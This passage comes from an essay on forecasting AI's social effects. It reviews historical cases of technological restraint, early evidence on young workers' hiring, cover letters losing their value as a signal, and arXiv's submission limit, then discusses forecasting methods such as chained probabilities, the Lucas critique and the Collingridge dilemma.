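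The account of how Japan lost its guns, which Noel Perrin popularised in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), is doubtful. The shoguns restricted production, but Japan never stopped making guns. Samurai continued to study gunnery, and the historian David Howell has described how farmers kept guns to drive off animals. In 1841, twelve years before Perry arrived, Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western artillery near the capital. Japan fell behind in weapons largely because its civil wars had ended and nobody needed better ones, which is closer to a lack of demand than to a refusal. The end of the story still supports Dafoe, since Japan could stay behind only until a stronger rival arrived.

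Nuclear power had different histories in different countries. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Germany did reject nuclear power, closing its last working reactors in 2023, and could do so because it had other sources of energy. Barnett and colleagues are right that substitutes made restraint easier.

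They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else is as powerful. But as a commenter on Kulveit's post pointed out, only nine states have them, and stockpiles have shrunk since the Cold War. Germany and Japan could have built them but relied on American protection instead, so even an overwhelming military advantage left some states a choice.

Human cloning looks like the clearest case of societies refusing a technology, since many countries have banned it and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But the bans have hardly been tested, because few people have had a strong reason to break them. Barnett and colleagues argue that human cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, and that any competitive benefit would take decades to appear. Another commenter on Kulveit's post thought that copies of great scientists would be an immense advantage, which would make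 the restraint more impressive, but a clone would take twenty years to grow up and might not share the original's talents. The technique is also dangerous. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in their successful experiment and got two healthy babies.

Societies have sometimes deliberately delayed the spread of a technology for a long time. China kept silk production from spreading westwards for centuries, even though anyone who learned the secret could have profited from it. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century was less successful, because smugglers took the designs abroad.

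AI promises a larger and quicker advantage than cloning and has fewer substitutes than nuclear power. None of these cases shows a society refusing such a technology for long while its rivals adopted it. But few societies have tried, so the record is weak evidence that refusal is impossible.

### What competition leaves open

The Mechanize essay moves from the claim that someone will build AI to the claim that AI will replace human workers, and then to the expectation that most people will benefit. Competition may do much more to determine whether a technology exists than how people use it or what social order follows.

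| Case | Adoption | Use | Social order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in Europe | Presses spread across most of the continent | Competing printers in many German cities, strict censorship in Spain | Protestant in some places, Catholic in others |
| Western weapons in Asia after 1850 | Japan and China both acquired them | Japan built a conscript army, while China's forces remained divided | Japan became an empire and later a democracy, while China's monarchy fell in 1912 |

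Barnett and colleagues cite printing as a technology that Catholic monarchies failed to control, which is true of Germany but not of Spain. Competition does not always produce a single social order, even within one state. *No True Scotland* includes among its unusual cases the Khitan, a people from the northern steppe who ruled part of China from the tenth century. They governed nomads and farmers through separate administrations for about two centuries while competing with a powerful Chinese neighbour.

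Rivalry between AI companies, and between the United States and China, makes it hard for any one of them to stop development alone. They have more freedom to decide how AI is used. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The contract did not slow the development of language models, and it will be harder to defend if studios elsewhere make good films without writers.

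Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that someone builds AI able to do most jobs, a 60% chance that employers then use it to replace most workers, and a 50% chance that those workers then lose their political influence. The chance of the whole sequence is 27%. Simultaneous invention and competition between states are evidence mainly for the first step. The other two depend more on laws, on who owns the systems, and on whether people organise while employers and governments still need them.

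## What do tests of AI's social effects show so far?

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have been able to measure some of AI's social effects instead of predicting them. The most useful evidence concerns young people's first office jobs, written job applications and scientific papers. All of it needs the same checks as the historical cases, because something other than AI may have caused the change, and a measure can change a lot without any change in the underlying social equilibrium.

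### A gap among the youngest workers

Old forecasts of mass unemployment still look wrong. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found no widespread job losses in American payroll records up to June 2026, but they did find fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI. To measure exposure, they ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on, with software development high and cleaning low, then divided them into five groups. The records come from the payroll company ADP and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

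Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level rather than 110%). The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still widening. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers have been hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but have not been dismissing them at a higher rate.

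This comparison resembles difference-in-differences, but without a law or accident that determined which occupations were exposed. Exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs for educated people, so anything else that affected such jobs after 2022 could have caused the same gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this and describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates.

Their best evidence that AI reduced young people's employment comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do the task for them, but it did not fall in the same way where they mostly used Claude to help them do it themselves. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce that difference.

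### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms postpone expansion. They usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so people looking for a first job suffer most. If the occupations most exposed to AI were also unusually sensitive to interest rates, a gap in entry-level hiring would have opened between them and other occupations even without AI.

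Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap hardly changed. The adjustment may not fully account for interest rates, because their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries such as construction. It could easily miss a software firm that had relied on cheap capital. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is better evidence that rates don't explain it.

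Pandemic hiring could mislead in another way. Suppose a firm normally employs 100 young programmers, takes on 20 more during a boom and then returns to 100. Anyone who measures from the peak will find a fall of one-sixth and may blame it on whatever technology arrived that year. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations did rise by about 13 percentage points, relative to the least exposed ones, up to mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom and had happened by November 2022, but the other 17 took relative employment in the exposed occupations well below its level before the pandemic.

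Education is the most serious rival explanation. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | ±10 |
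| All three | −8 | ±11 |

Adjusting for degrees halves the estimate and leaves it barely distinguishable from zero. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, employers may have avoided them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the lower figure is closer to the truth. But if AI is good at what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. As with the pill and abortion, the two possible causes mostly reached the same people. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so there are few unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones.

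The size of the gap also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the government's large American Community Survey, and the survey's figure is compatible with zero. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster. ADP's clients include few very small firms, and some young people may have found work at firms outside the sample.

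AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some American office jobs. The 19% gap is a poor estimate of that effect because it also includes the effects of every other difference between those jobs and others, and it may not hold for the whole country.

### France, Canada and Denmark

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could do or assist with more of the tasks. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

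Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, had a headline saying that AI had "destroyed" those contracts, which goes much too far. Contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. If 100 of a firm's 1,000 staff usually leave each year but only 80 do, the firm needs only 80 recruits to stay the same size, so hiring falls by a fifth although no job has disappeared. The 20 people it would otherwise have hired are still worse off. But people also stay in their jobs when vacancies are scarce for other reasons, so this pattern alone is not enough to attribute the fall in hiring to AI.

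In a Banque de France survey from early 2026, 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those users reported productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). AI may have raised productivity in computer programming, however. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that programming employment began to fall in both France and the United States while output kept rising, and that young entrants bore most of the adjustment. Weak demand would normally have reduced output too, so higher productivity explains this pattern better, although firms could also have sent work abroad.

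MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something besides AI was at work. AI could still have made matters worse in exposed jobs, which would show up as a larger fall in hiring there. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* also finds little sign of a large effect, but it finds hints that some people are having more trouble finding work in the most exposed occupations.

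The Danish results look most at odds with the American ones. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, journalism and customer support. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official records of pay and hours. Some employers encouraged chatbot use, which raised it from 47% to 83%. Using difference-in-differences, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time.

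These studies differ partly because they measured different things.

| Country | Main comparison | Result | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | A 19% gap in employment | Anything else that hit exposed occupations |
| France | Young people's permanent hires in more and less exposed occupations | A larger fall in exposed occupations | The same, and fewer departures |
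| Canada | Youth hiring in more and less exposed jobs | No broad evidence of a substantial AI effect | A small effect hidden by a general slowdown |
| Denmark | Workers whose employers did and did not encourage chatbots | No effect on pay or hours above 1% | Effects on people whom nobody hired, or on whole occupations |

The Danish and American results can both be right. Humlum and Vestergaard's main estimates cover people who already had jobs, while the American gap comes almost entirely from people who were not hired. If chatbots made every customer support centre in Denmark cautious about recruiting, a comparison between those centres would miss that effect, as in the imaginary telephone example. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks alone.

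So far, studies of jobs have measured how many young people employers hire. Young workers still seem to start at the bottom and learn from senior colleagues, since firms still recruit juniors and pay them much as before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. This pattern could still break down if employers came to rely on hiring experienced people trained elsewhere. But experienced staff would then become scarce and expensive, giving firms a reason to train juniors again.

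### When tailored letters stopped working

There is better evidence that a social equilibrium has changed in job applications. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a demanding act can reveal ability, even if it has no other use, as long as it is easier for able people than for others.

Suppose a freelancer can expect to earn $5 more from an application if the employer thinks they are capable. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes $3 worth of effort for a capable freelancer and $7 worth for a less capable one. Only capable freelancers write such letters, so employers can treat a tailored letter as a sign of ability. If better software cuts the less capable freelancer's effort to $5.50 worth, they still won't write one, because the effort outweighs the $5 gain. But if a chatbot cuts everyone's effort to 10 cents' worth, everyone sends a tailored letter, and employers can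 no longer use it to judge ability.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this collapse on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a brief letter. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the job. They measured effort by the time between opening the advertisement and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

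Before ChatGPT, those 90 seconds were informative. Freelancers who spent longer on their letters wrote higher-scoring ones, and those with higher-scoring letters were more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter one standard deviation better raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26.

By the spring of 2024, the same improvement in a letter was worth about $15, and the scores no longer predicted a five-star result. Letters from the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. Among freelancers who used the tool, those who spent longer on an application got lower scores. Only 14% of applications after ChatGPT's release used this tool, though freelancers presumably wrote others with outside chatbots. Employers could not tell which letters were written with AI, so freelancers who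 still wrote their own also lost much of the benefit of a good letter.

The timing supports AI as the cause. Scores jumped in April 2023, when the site introduced its tool, even when Galdin and Silbert compared the same freelancers over time. But they had no comparison group of employers whom chatbots had not reached. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, so employers may have paid less attention to letters simply because they had more to read. AI could have caused that increase too, by making letters easier to write, in which case it would have reduced employers' attention indirectly.

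*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) had a better comparison group. It compared freelancers on the same site who had access to the site's tool with those who did not. Access made letters fit the advertisement more closely and brought more replies from employers. But the tool also made everyone's letters less useful, as the link between a letter's fit and the chance of a reply weakened by 51% and employers gave more weight to applicants' past work.

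### Who gets hired without the signal

Galdin and Silbert could not observe who would have got each job without chatbots, so they built a model of the market before ChatGPT. They estimated each freelancer's ability and costs from prices and effort, then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information.

| Outcome | Change without informative letters |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth | −19% |
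| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average pay for a job | −5% |
| Jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Total benefit to employers and freelancers | −1% |

Employers lose almost nothing in the simulation, because the less able people they hire charge less. The losses fall mainly on able freelancers who charge more and can no longer show why they are worth it. If able freelancers had also been the cheapest, employers could have found them by price alone. A study that measured only total output would have found almost no effect, even though who gets the work changes considerably.

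These figures describe a simulated market. As Galdin and Silbert acknowledge, the direction of the result follows largely from the model, in which able people find it easier to write good letters. The simulated employers also have little other useful information, since details such as an applicant's country and reputation on the site explain only about 3% of the differences in estimated ability. Real employers can ask for a sample of work or send questions, and Cui and colleagues' finding about past work suggests that they do adapt. The real effect on able freelancers with a good record is therefore probably smaller than 19%. Able newcomers have no record and may do worse.

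An earlier experiment by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton gives a reason for caution. On another hiring site, they offered a random group of job seekers software that corrected the writing in their CVs. Employers hired those people 8% more often and were no less satisfied with them. If clumsy writing had been a useful warning, employers should have been less satisfied. Most likely, better spelling helps employers understand an applicant, while a tailored letter used to show that the applicant had paid attention to that particular job, and AI weakens only this second kind of evidence.

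Outside freelancing sites, most evidence that employers have changed how they select people is anecdotal. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one round of in-person interviews. Google was mainly responding to candidates who used AI during video interviews, but the logic is similar, since an interviewer in the room can see who is doing the work. Cover letters also mattered more on Freelancer.com than they do to employers who check degrees and references and interview every finalist.

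### arXiv rations submissions

The effort of writing also limited how much people wrote. Scientists post papers on the website arXiv before journals review them, and its moderators only check that each paper belongs there. That was enough partly because a paper took weeks to write, which discouraged people with little to report.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". A year earlier, arXiv had stopped accepting most computer science surveys and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had reviewed them, because AI had made them easy to produce.

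Nobody can observe how many papers scientists would have submitted without AI, but the earlier trend gives a rough idea. Annual submissions grew by about 9% a year between 2014 and 2021. At that rate, monthly submissions would have risen from about 20,000 in September 2024 to about 24,000 two years later. The actual total was some 16,000 higher, so the trend doesn't explain 40% of it. AI tools are the obvious candidate for much of this excess, but it also includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as the rush of people into AI research.

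*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) gives a more direct estimate by tracking individual scientists. It identified likely users of language models from the wording of their abstracts and compared their output with that of similar scientists. After people started using the models, they posted about a third more papers on arXiv. Scientists may take up a chatbot just when they have a lot to write, which would exaggerate the effect. But the data end in mid-2024, when models could polish a paper but do little of the research. If every scientist had increased output by a third on top of the old trend, monthly submissions would have reached about 32,000, well short of 40,363. Either AI's effect has grown since 2024, or something else contributed.

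The number of papers also doesn't measure their quality. Some of the extra papers may report good research that AI made possible, and some help scientists who struggle to write in English. But Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished writing had become a worse guide to merit. More complex language went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for papers written without AI, but with a worse chance for papers written with it. Editors who used to take fluent prose as a sign of care now have the same problem as employers on Freelancer.com.

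The limit may not reduce the total by much. Most scientists never submitted more than two papers a month, and the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so five co-authors can still post ten papers a month between them.

A limit again gives authors a reason to hold back weak papers, since each one takes a place that a better paper could have had. But it does not meet Spence's condition that a signal should be easier for able people to send. A productive scientist with four good papers has to hold two back or find a co-author to submit them, while someone with one worthless paper a month can post it as easily as before.

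## How should AI's effects on a social order be forecast?

On Freelancer.com, AI made tailored letters a poor guide to ability within about a year and a half. It is tempting to predict that ordinary employers will give up on written applications too. The historical cases suggest eight steps for turning a hunch like that into a forecast that somebody can check:

1. Define the outcome so precisely that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened. Historians still argue about when feudalism began.
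2. State the date and the scale, since a technology can change a few firms and leave the country as it was, or only hasten a change that was already coming.
3. Write out every link between the technology and the outcome, so that critics can attack each one, as they did with the stirrup.
4. Forecast adoption separately from capability. Hinton was better at predicting what software could do with a scan than what hospitals would do with radiologists.
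5. Name the rival causes, because legal abortion probably did much of what economists had credited to the pill.
6. Choose a comparison group before the results are in.
7. List the ways institutions might respond.
8. Say what evidence would change the forecast.

Take the forecast that most large British employers will stop using written applications as a first filter by 2030.

### What counts as stopping

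The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British membership body, surveys recruiters every year. Its 2026 report covers 155 employers and more than 1.7 million applications, so its 2030 report could settle the question, though the answer depends heavily on the wording. In *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025), 93% of employers used questions on an online form at the first stage, and 41% screened CVs. If all those questions call for a written answer, at most 7% of employers have given up written applications as a first filter. If the questions are all factual, such as whether the applicant may work in Britain, 59% have given them up and the forecast has already come true.

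A checkable version would be that, in the 2029–30 recruitment cycle, more than half of the employers surveyed by the Institute of Student Employers (ISE) reject nobody because of a CV, cover letter or written answer until after the first test or interview. They could still reject candidates earlier over grades or work permits. An employer that uses AI to score cover letters would not meet the definition, because it is still screening on them. The ISE's *How employers are actually managing record applications* (2026) reports that the law firm A&O Shearman assesses candidates before it screens applications. The firm would probably meet the definition, although it still reads what candidates write. The ISE would need to add a question to its survey to check the forecast. Suppose it did, and found that 25% of employers already met the definition.

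The forecaster should also say which employers to compare, because different employers answer the survey each year. The published average was 140 applications per graduate vacancy in both 2024 and 2025, but among employers who gave figures for both years, the average rose from 123 to 140.

This outcome is only a small part of a social order. Employers could replace letters with tests and still hire the same kinds of people. Forecasting who gets professional jobs requires a second outcome, such as the share of graduate recruits from poor families.

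### Too many letters, or letters that mean nothing?

Employers might drop written applications because AI has made them uninformative, or because there are too many to read. AI is only one reason there are so many. Tyler (2026), in *The application explosion*, also blames a weak job market, a habit of applying first and deciding later, and lower academic requirements. The share of employers asking for at least an upper second-class degree fell from 71% in 2015–16 to 47% in 2024–25.

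The timing gives mixed evidence on whether AI increased job applications. Applications per vacancy rose from 38 to 86 in the two decades to 2022–23, almost entirely before ChatGPT. They jumped to 140 a year later, which fits AI as a cause, but the published average has hardly moved since. *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026) reports that it was 141 in 2026. Prospects, a British careers service, found that 66% of people applying for 101 to 200 jobs used AI to write CVs and cover letters, compared with 40% of those making 20 applications or fewer. AI may have led people to apply for more jobs, or people desperate for work may have been more likely both to use AI and to apply widely.

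A comparison group could help separate the two explanations. In 2025, 21% of employers received fewer applications per hire than the year before. If these employers drop written applications as quickly as the rest, the applications have probably stopped being informative. If only employers with too many applications drop them, the cause is the volume. Recruiters copy each other, though, which could make the difference harder to see.

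### Putting numbers on the links

AI can already write a good job application, so the forecast depends on how quickly applicants and employers adopt new habits. Applicants are well ahead. In 2025, 94% of the employers who screened CVs still did it entirely by hand. A third were redesigning their selection process because of generative AI, up from 23% a year earlier, and another 46% were reviewing it.

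Employers have good reason to be slow. Those in the 2025 survey filled 97% of their graduate vacancies, and 93% said they could often or almost always find the quality they wanted. Ulster University reported that year that traditional recruitment methods in Northern Ireland had withstood the disruption. But trust is falling. The share of employers who had suspected or confirmed misconduct by applicants rose from 85% in 2025 to 92% in 2026 (Tech Times UK, *'It's Like an Autocue'*, 2026). In Norway, many employers no longer trust cover letters when choosing candidates (Kragh, *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications*, 2026).

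The probabilities below are illustrative. Each assumes that all the earlier links have held.

| Link | Probability | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Most applicants use AI to write their applications | 95% | 95% |
| Most large employers decide that written applications no longer identify good candidates | 70% | 67% |
| Employers have an alternative they can afford and defend as fair | 90% | 60% |
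| More than half have switched by 2029–30 | 50% | 30% |

Institutional responses mainly affect the last link. Coca-Cola Europe, which received 9,000 applications for six graduate roles, now accepts applications for two or three weeks instead of four. Other employers raise their academic requirements or give applicants a quiz to deter those who would dislike the job. These measures could reduce the number of applications enough for recruiters to keep reading them.

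The outcome could also happen without this chain. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the first three links fails, and employers might still switch in that case, for instance because tests are cheaper than readers. If the probability that they would is 25%, this adds 10 percentage points (40% × 25%) and brings the total probability of the outcome to 40%.

The 40% chance that most employers will switch is different from AI's effect on that chance. Applications were piling up before ChatGPT, so suppose the chance without AI would have been 20%. AI has then doubled it to 40%. If most employers do switch, and AI never prevents a switch, there is only a 50% chance that the outcome depended on AI.

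### Finding the link that matters

Changing one estimate at a time shows which links deserve more research.

| Change | New forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Applicants' use of AI: 95% to 99% | 41% |
| Employers losing confidence in written applications: 70% to 90% | 44% |
| Other routes: 25% to 50% | 50% |
| Employers switching in time: 50% to 80% | 58% |
| Employers switching in time: 50% to 20% | 22% |

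Better information about how well AI writes would hardly change the forecast, but information about how long large employers take to replace a selection method could raise it from 22% to 58%. This is common in forecasts about AI, because people test the models constantly and study personnel departments much less.

A forecaster should also say in advance what evidence would change the forecast. Suppose the 2028 survey finds that over 40% of employers have switched. The forecaster might think this result 70% likely if the forecast will come true and 15% likely if it won't. The result would raise the forecast from 40% to 76% (0.28 ÷ 0.37). A lower share would reduce it to 19%. Writing these figures down beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

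### When people adapt to the rule

The third link assumes that tests will still work once most employers use them. A&O Shearman found that candidates who scored high in its first assessment tended to do well later in the process, but that finding reflects how applicants behaved at the time. If every large employer relied on online tests, applicants would have much more reason to practise for them or have AI take them.

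In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas explained why relationships of this kind fail. Economists had used estimates of people's past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. But people act partly on what they expect a government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the economists had measured. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

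His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Each seller in his model sees the price of its own goods but not the general level of prices. When its price rises, it can't tell whether its goods are in demand or everything is getting dearer. It attributes only a fraction θ of an unexpected rise to its own market:

θ = τ² ÷ (σ² + τ²)

Here τ² is how much prices vary between markets, and σ² is how much the general price level varies around what people expected. Sellers produce more when they think their own goods are in demand. Output therefore exceeds its normal level by θβ times unexpected inflation, where β measures how strongly sellers respond.

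Suppose θβ is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. Output is 0.5% above normal in years when inflation is 3%, and 0.5% below in years when it is 1%. An economist with these data might advise the government to aim for 6% inflation to raise output 2% above normal. That would work only until people expected 6% inflation, and then output would return to normal. If the policy also made prices more erratic, surprise inflation would have less effect on output. For example, θ is 0.5 when σ² equals τ², but falls to 0.25 if σ² triples.

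The relationship between letters and ability on Freelancer.com broke down for a similar reason, though a technology rather than a government changed people's behaviour. This is a serious problem for forecasts that assume universal adoption would have the same effect as adoption by a few firms. Lucas thought economists could still forecast a few months ahead by constantly adjusting their models, though some policy changes would upset even those forecasts. He also saw some hope of forecasting the effects of a new rule if everyone affected understood it. For example, if employers announced that all tests would be supervised in person from 2028, results from earlier supervised tests would be a reasonable guide, but not results from unsupervised online tests.

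### Forecasts that change what happens

Employers may also react to the forecast itself. The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He pointed out that predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not influence its orbit. Other scholars have kept rediscovering the idea, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). The philosopher Karl Popper, for example, called it the "Oedipus effect".

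If the ISE announced that most employers would soon drop written applications, some members would drop them sooner than planned. But software firms might also respond by selling tools that pass the tests, and employers who heard about the tools might decide to keep the letters. Merton called a forecast that helps make itself false a "suicidal prophecy".

A forecast can influence the outcome and still be wrong. Suppose the chance that most employers switch is 30% plus a quarter of the probability the ISE publishes. Publishing 80% would make the true chance 50%, but publishing 40% would make it 40%, so that forecast would be accurate even though everyone had read it. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that at least one accurate forecast exists whenever people respond smoothly to the published figure. There can be several, particularly if employers mostly do what they think others will do.

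Forecasters rarely know people's reactions that precisely, but they can at least say whether a forecast assumes that anybody acts on it. A warning that something will happen if nobody changes course is a conditional forecast, so it has not failed if a government listens and prevents the harm.

### When to give scenarios

A forecaster can answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, such as 40%, but someone planning for 2030 may also want to know how many employers will have switched. A single best guess at that number could be badly misleading because the change may reach a tipping point, as crowd behavior does in threshold models.

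Suppose applicants send 1.5 million AI-written applications a year, divided evenly among whichever of 100 employers still accept them. If 25 employers have switched to another filter, the other 75 receive 20,000 each. When 50 are left, they receive 30,000 each, and when 25 are left, they receive 60,000 each. Each employer that switches gives the rest more reason to follow. But if the next few employers are willing to read 20,000 applications, the remaining 75 all keep accepting them.

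| Scenario | Probability | Employers switched by 2030 | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and interviews replace writing | 40% | about 85% | Several large employers in one sector switch in the same year |
| People go on reading applications | 35% | about 30% | Employers shorten application periods and raise grade requirements |
| AI scores what AI has written | 25% | about 25% | More employers buy software to rank CVs |

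The probability-weighted average of these figures is 51%, which is a poor forecast because the forecaster thinks a share near 51% is unlikely. The scenarios also require different preparations. A university careers service would teach test practice in the first and clear writing in the second. The third is quite plausible, since 62% of employers in the 2025 survey expected to use AI in recruitment.

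Scenarios are worth the effort when outcomes fall into widely separated groups, as they do here. If the number of employers switching each year were fairly steady, a single estimate with a margin of error would be more informative. Scenarios are much less useful without probabilities, because almost any result will resemble one of them.

### Does multiplying make big changes look impossible?

Multiplying probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of less than 2%. After Trump had survived four of them, the same arithmetic gave 25%, while prediction markets gave 74%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His list of mistakes, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's blog post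 *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), begins with failing to assume at each stage that every earlier stage succeeded. A candidate who has survived four stages, for example, is probably stronger than the forecaster thought.

Treating the links in a forecast as independent can greatly underestimate the chance that all of them hold. Suppose a social change needs five links, and each looks 60% likely. Multiplying gives 0.6⁵, or 8%. But suppose all five depend on whether AI turns out to be cheap and reliable, which has a 50% chance. If it does, each link is 90% likely, and if it doesn't, each is 30% likely. The average for each link is still 60%, but the chance of all five is now (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) ÷ 2, or 30%. This error is especially likely in the biggest forecasts about AI, because many of their links depend on how capable AI becomes.

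Leaving out other routes also lowers the forecast, which in the hiring example would have fallen from 40% to 30%. Counting the same route more than once makes the forecast too high. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, but if the ten are one idea described in ten ways, the chance is still 10%.

The objection applies to careless use of the method, but a forecaster can correct for much of the error. Before working through the links, the forecaster can estimate the outcome directly from a reference class, such as how often large employers have replaced a selection method within four years. If that estimate is 40% and the chain gives 8%, the chain has probably left out a route to the outcome or treated related links as independent.

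The objection is stronger against the first step. Nobody can assign a probability to an outcome that nobody has thought of, and some of a technology's largest effects may be unforeseen. Ogburn's team missed radar and the computer altogether. Allowing for unknown routes to an outcome helps only when someone has already identified the outcome. To catch unforeseen effects, governments need people who watch for changes that no forecast mentioned, such as the sudden growth in submissions to arXiv.

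### Acting before the evidence is in

Waiting would produce better evidence, but by then the change may be hard to reverse. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this the dilemma of control. Early on, when people could still change a technology, they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but by then, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, knowledge and control usually conflict because many effects become visible only after people have built the technology into their economic and social life.

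The dilemma gets worse if technology speeds up and institutions do not. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) cites Larry Downes's argument that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. A government that takes four years to gather evidence and legislate could then be regulating models that nobody uses any more.

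In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued for making decisions that people can easily correct, rather than trying to predict better. He recommended keeping several options open, choosing systems that tolerate mistakes, and preventing any one technology from becoming so entrenched that nobody can remove it. Many small units, for example, leave more room to change course than a few very large ones. This is good advice, but forecasts are still useful because someone has to decide which mistakes are worth guarding against.

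A rough probability is often enough for that. Suppose a ministry fears that a sudden switch to tests would shut out applicants who can't afford coaching. Free practice materials would cost £10 million and, if the switch happened, would prevent £40 million of harm. The ministry should pay for them if the chance of a switch is above 25% (10 ÷ 40). At 40% it should act, even though the switch will probably not happen. Only the lowest of the six forecasts in the table of changes, 22%, would lead to a different decision, so the ministry would gain little from arguing over whether the true figure is 41% or 58%.

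This calculation becomes less reliable as the imagined harm grows. Permanently losing political influence would be so harmful to people that even a tiny probability of it would seem to justify almost any measure. But the measures can also do lasting harm. A law banning AI from job applications, for example, would be hard to enforce and might be hard to repeal. When the probability is vague and the harm enormous, the best early measures are cheap, easy to undo and useful in several scenarios.

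Employers could take one such measure now by letting a random sample of applicants skip the first filter. A firm with 9,000 applicants could choose 180, or 2%. If they did as well in interviews as those who had passed the filter, the firm would learn within one recruitment cycle that the filter was worthless. Repeating this every year would also show whether a new test was becoming less useful as applicants adapted to it.
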